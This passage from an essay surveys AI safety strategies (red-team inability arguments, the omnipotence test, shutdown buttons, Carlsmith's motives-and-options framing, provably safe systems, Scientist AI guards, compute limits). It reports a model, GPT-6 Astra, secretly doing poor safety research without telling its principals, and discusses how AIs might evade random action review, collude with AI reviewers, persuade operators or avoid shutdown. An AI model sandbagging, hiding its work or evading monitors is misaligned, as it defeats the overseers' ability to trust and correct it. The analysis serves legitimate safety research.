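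A claim that a model cannot get past its safeguards is narrower, but a red team has to support it in much the same way, by looking for a way past and failing to find one. Clymer and colleagues give the red team some advantages, including knowledge of the defences, the chance to try again after each failure and AI assistance. They doubt this would be enough against a model whose work is superhuman, because its plans for evading the safeguards might be superhuman too. But the model may not be able to devote all its computing power to such plans, which could leave the red team ahead for longer.

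Testers can check whether a model can do some things that they cannot do themselves. For example, they can hide a string in a computer system and see whether the model finds it. Mythos's attack on HAWK was similarly easy to check. So if a harm depends on one well-understood and very difficult step, people may be able to show that a model cannot do that step, even after it has surpassed them in most other respects.

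This argument is harder to make for harms that a model could bring about in many ways, such as gaining control of the computers it runs on. Testers have to know which abilities each strategy needs, and a strategy they would not recognise may need none of the abilities they tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at Astra's launch that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

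Shah and colleagues hope to avoid a contest with a vastly superior model by moving in small steps. They assume that abilities will not jump suddenly if developers add computing power and research effort gradually, so a safety method only has to work for the next few generations of models and can then be revised. Progress may still be fast in calendar time, so they expect AI systems to take over more of the safety work. The red team would then consist largely of AI systems only slightly weaker than the one under test. Its failure to find a dangerous strategy would be good evidence of safety only if those systems had tried as hard as they could, but Astra did less than it could on safety research without telling the people it was working for.

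## Can a design be safe without relying on the AI's limits?

Developers who distrust their own judgment of what an AI can do might try to build one that would do no harm however capable it was. Part of this approach is what Yudkowsky calls the non-adversarial principle, which is never to run a search for ways to hurt oneself and count on the search to fail.

Suppose developers want to keep an AI off the internet. They could disconnect its computer, but an AI that wanted to get online might look for a way around this, such as persuading a technician to help. Under the principle, the developers first work out how to build an AI that would stay offline even if somebody plugged in the cable by mistake, and then leave the cable unplugged anyway.

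### A system with unlimited power

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky proposed a way to find designs that rely on the AI's limits for safety. The designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do harm, only ignorance or weakness was holding it back. Yudkowsky treats that reliance as a bug, even if nobody expects the AI to gain such powers.

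He compares it to a fault in a rocket's software that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would not ignore the fault even if no such alignment was due for a century. The fault would show that the program handled some general case wrongly, and the same mistake might cause trouble much sooner in another form.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, because the AI can pass either by using unlimited power well or by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself.

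The self-pausing system in MIRI's 2017 dialogue is an example. Suppose a programmer watching an AI improve needs ten minutes to notice a problem and press a stop button. If the AI's ability doubles every month, ten minutes is fast enough. If it doubles every minute, the AI will be about a thousand times (2¹⁰) as capable by the time the programmer presses the button. An AI that suspends itself after every 10 per cent of improvement will stop at that point whether it took a year or a millisecond to get there. It continues only if the programmer approves, so the programmer doesn't have to react in time to stop it.

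This design still assumes that the measure of improvement is accurate and that the pause works. Yudkowsky accepts that the system might malfunction, but he would rather worry about that than about a system that hurts people when it works as intended. The design also assumes that the AI doesn't want to avoid the pause. If it does, it may look for improvements that the measure misses, and the developers are again relying on its search to fail.

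### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* separates three ways to get good behaviour from an advanced AI. They differ in what would happen if the AI unexpectedly gained access to the internet.

| Approach | What the AI does with the access | What the designers have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Uses it to do good | The AI wants good outcomes and can tell which actions lead to them |
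| Limiting | Nothing, because nobody has approved this kind of activity | The AI keeps to approved activities |
| Opposing | Harm, if it can | The AI cannot get past the barriers that keep it offline |

Only opposing the AI depends directly on a claim about what it cannot do. Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on directing and limiting it, and to add opposition as a backup, such as a large red lever that cuts off the electricity.

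Directing can be surprisingly demanding, even for a simple shutdown button. An AI with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the task. Arbital lists four things the designers would have to ensure: the AI must want the button to exist, want it to reflect what the operators decide, not try to influence whether they press it, and want pressing it to lead to an orderly shutdown and nothing else. An AI that met only the first condition might keep the button working but persuade the operators never to press it. Limiting would instead mean building an AI that never thinks about the button.

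### From abilities to aims

Nobody can run the omnipotence test as an experiment. Developers have to use an AI's behavior with the options it has now to predict how it would use options it has never had. An AI that wants to help and an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity may behave identically, so the low cheating rates of some 2026 models are also hard to interpret.

If people cannot work out everything a far more capable mind can do, they may be no better at working out what it wants. Developers would then have replaced the claim that the AI cannot escape with the claim that it does not want to, and they might believe both for the same poor reason, that they have seen no evidence against either.

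One reply is that designers choose what they build. A bank has no say in what burglars want, but an AI's aims result from its developers' decisions, and the developers can refuse to run a design they do not understand. This reply works better for a program that people write line by line than for a trained network, because developers of a network choose the examples and the rewards and then have to find out what aims resulted.

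A barrier that relies on an AI's limits becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more capable, but a claim about the AI's aims need not. If an AI truly wants to stay off the internet, a more capable version will be better at staying off it. This holds only if its aims stay the same as it learns more and meets new options, which the developers would also have to establish.

Finally, Yudkowsky would still put barriers around the AI. He wants designers to design the AI on the assumption that every barrier will fail. When they then build the barriers, he wants them to assume that the design has failed. At that stage, he thinks it is reasonable to estimate what the AI could do and to rely on the laws of physics. He would put its computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, even if the AI had no goal of transmitting. He objects to a plan that works only if such estimates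 are right.

### Motives and options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), gives the barriers a larger role. In his account, an AI "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power people did not intend it to have, when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Developers can prevent this by shaping the AI's motives or by changing its options. To change the options, they can make rogue plans less likely to succeed or make cooperation more attractive, for example by promising to reward an AI that reports its own misalignment.

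The main difficulty with restricting an advanced AI's options is again that people may not foresee or recognise its strategies. Even recognisable strategies can escape review. Suppose reviewers check a random 10 per cent of an AI's actions. A plan that takes 50 actions has a 0.5 per cent chance of going unchecked (0.9⁵⁰), but a plan that takes three has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³). Reviewers may also catch a plan too late to stop it, for example if a review takes a day and the plan takes an hour.

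AI reviewers could check far more actions than humans could, and much faster. But any reviewer able to recognise superhuman strategies might itself have bad motives and cooperate with the AI it is reviewing. Carlsmith calls relying on such reviewers "extremely dicey".

He recommends working on both motives and options as fully as possible, so that each protects against failure of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with bad motives. If barriers would stop a badly motivated AI 90 per cent of the time, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. If the AI is a superintelligence that the barriers would stop only 5 per cent of the time, they reduce the chance of disaster only from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

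Carlsmith therefore expects restrictions to work best on early systems, which could help researchers develop a mature science of AI motives before anyone builds a superintelligence. His plan still depends on those early systems being unable to get past their restrictions, and developers would have to support that claim with inability arguments. It also depends on the systems doing the research properly. GPT-6 Astra secretly did poor work on safety tasks, which suggests that early systems may not do the research properly even when they pose no threat of escape.

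### Requiring a proof before every action

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely on one limit, that no AI can do what is provably impossible. They would let AI systems write programs, but only with a formal proof that each program meets a specification approved by people. The AI may also write the proof, but not the checker that verifies it. Finding a proof might take great ingenuity, but checking it is easy, and one general-purpose checker is only 300 lines long.

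Computers would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and other dangerous machines would have similar rules. If terrorists wanted an AI to design a virus and spread it by drone, they would have to get past the checks in the design software, the data centre, the machine that makes the DNA and the drone's controls.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof must fail in some case, and that a powerful AI may well find that case. But a failure can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, nobody can prove that an intruder will never open a lock with a 256-bit key, because a lucky guess would open it, but an intruder who could only guess would need about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average.

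They were right to expect rapid progress in automated proof. By late 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures in a form that computers could check. It is still hard to decide what to prove about a machine that acts in the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, the model might describe how current flows as demand changes. The specification might be that no cable carries more than its limit, and the verifier would check each command before it took effect.

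The guarantee is only as good as the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only 37 per cent if the chance of error per step, ε, is one in a thousand, but 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. However, an AI that searches for effective plans may tend to choose ones that rely on the model's errors, just as the selection process that bred a radio used effects its designers had overlooked. An estimate of ε from ordinary operation could then be far too low for those plans.

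### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such models are possible for the dangers people care about most. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a tool to prove that certain faults were absent from the landing software, but they did not prove that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest.

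Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dickson argues that to prove a DNA sequence harmless, a verifier would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even with a proof, a buyer would have trouble confirming that their machine matched the one the proof described.

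Omohundro replied that he had never proposed simulating bodies. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of harmless sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine could make nothing else. The proof would then not need to cover biology, because the board would judge which sequences were harmless. Any new medicine would also have to wait for the board's approval.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model can support a guarantee by showing that a temperature will stay below 50, without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, a verifier could reject any virus with a protein that might let it into a human cell, without working out what the virus would do there. This would rule out some useful gene therapies, and it would miss viruses that do harm without entering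 human cells, such as those that destroy crops.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. But if a persuasive AI could get an operator to do anything, the list has to include everything the operator can do. The proof can then succeed only if no action by the operator could cause a disaster.

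Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI needs accurate predictions to carry out a dangerous plan, so if it can be dangerous, an accurate model must be possible. This does not quite follow, because the AI only has to predict the results of one plan well enough, and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas the defender's model has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

Ammann accepts that the method does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do. She presents it as a way to contain and use AI systems that are dangerous but "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles" by computation alone. So the method still depends on a claim about what the AI cannot do. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid relying on that limit by proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack on the hardware, but this proof requires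 a complete account of how anyone could tamper with the hardware.

A commenter who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and others drafted their proposal made the strongest objection. The commenter said that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly welcomed verified software but said it was no substitute for other work on AI safety.

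The main public programme has since moved towards the settings where proof works best. ARIA, a British government research agency, had planned to fund a general-purpose system of this kind, but in November 2025 it halted its search for a team to build one. ARIA (2025) instead described a broader set of tools for checking software and hardware. The agency now applies the work to cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid progress of leading AI systems. Better software would make a box more secure, but it would not make the people guarding the box harder to persuade.

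### An AI that explains but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating intelligence from agency, the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Its "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. The answers are probabilities, so the system can express doubt when several theories fit. It is trained to explain human behaviour, whereas chatbots are trained to imitate it, including the deception.

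People could use the Scientist AI for research or to guard against harm from an AI that does act. Before each action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. That limit would have to be very strict. If it allowed actions with up to a one in a million chance of serious harm, and agents took a billion actions a year, the expected number of serious harms could be as high as 1,000 a year.

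A Scientist AI could know as much as the agent it guards against, whereas a human guard may know far less. If the Scientist AI worked, it would be the trustworthy superhuman reviewer that Carlsmith's approach lacks.

But the guard is also a grader, so Turner's objection applies to it. An agent that considers millions of plans may find the few that the guard wrongly rates as safe. People could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer.

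Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agency might emerge without anyone intending it. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If training rewarded the AI whenever its published forecasts came true, it might learn to influence the world by making such forecasts. The researchers would therefore keep the training score independent of the AI's effects on the world. They also suggest asking the AI only hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

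Their proposal can work without people knowing what the agent could do, but only if the agent cannot find harmful actions that the guard rates as safe, and training cannot give the guard hidden aims of its own. Developers could test for the guard's mistakes by paying people, or training other AI systems, to look for them. The guard's aims would be as hard to determine as those of any other trained network.

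### Leaving it unbuilt

If nobody builds a superintelligence, nobody has to contain it, prove it safe or guard against it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for stopping before that point. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that people could get most of the benefits from "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. A program that is superhuman at designing proteins but can do nothing else would qualify, as would a general assistant that acts only under close supervision.

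Aguirre would make companies measure and report the computing power they use, and would set hard limits on how much anyone may use to train or run an AI. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits through them, partly with security features built into the chips.

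This plan also depends on impossibility claims, including the claim that nobody can build a superintelligence with less computing power than the limit allows. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after five years a system under the limit could do what once took 243 times as much computing. Omohundro, in his reply to critics of formal verification, worried that even small models running on phones might soon be able to cause harm. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would affect ordinary computers.

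Another claim is that nobody can evade the inspectors by hiding chips or turning a permitted tool into an autonomous agent. Companies and governments have strong reasons to try, because they are racing for profit and military advantage, as Aguirre himself describes. Critics of Tool AI argue that it would be uncompetitive and easy to convert into an agent.

But these opponents are people, and inspectors have experience estimating what people can do. A defence against them only has to make evasion too expensive or too likely to be noticed, which is how most security already works. Inspection would become harder if evaders used AI systems just below the limit, though inspectors could use such systems too.

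Aguirre would consider more autonomous systems once people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to delay superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. A halt would give researchers time to study how training produces motives in weaker systems, where a wrong answer would not be catastrophic. To end the halt, somebody would still have to judge from those weaker systems what a superintelligence would want.
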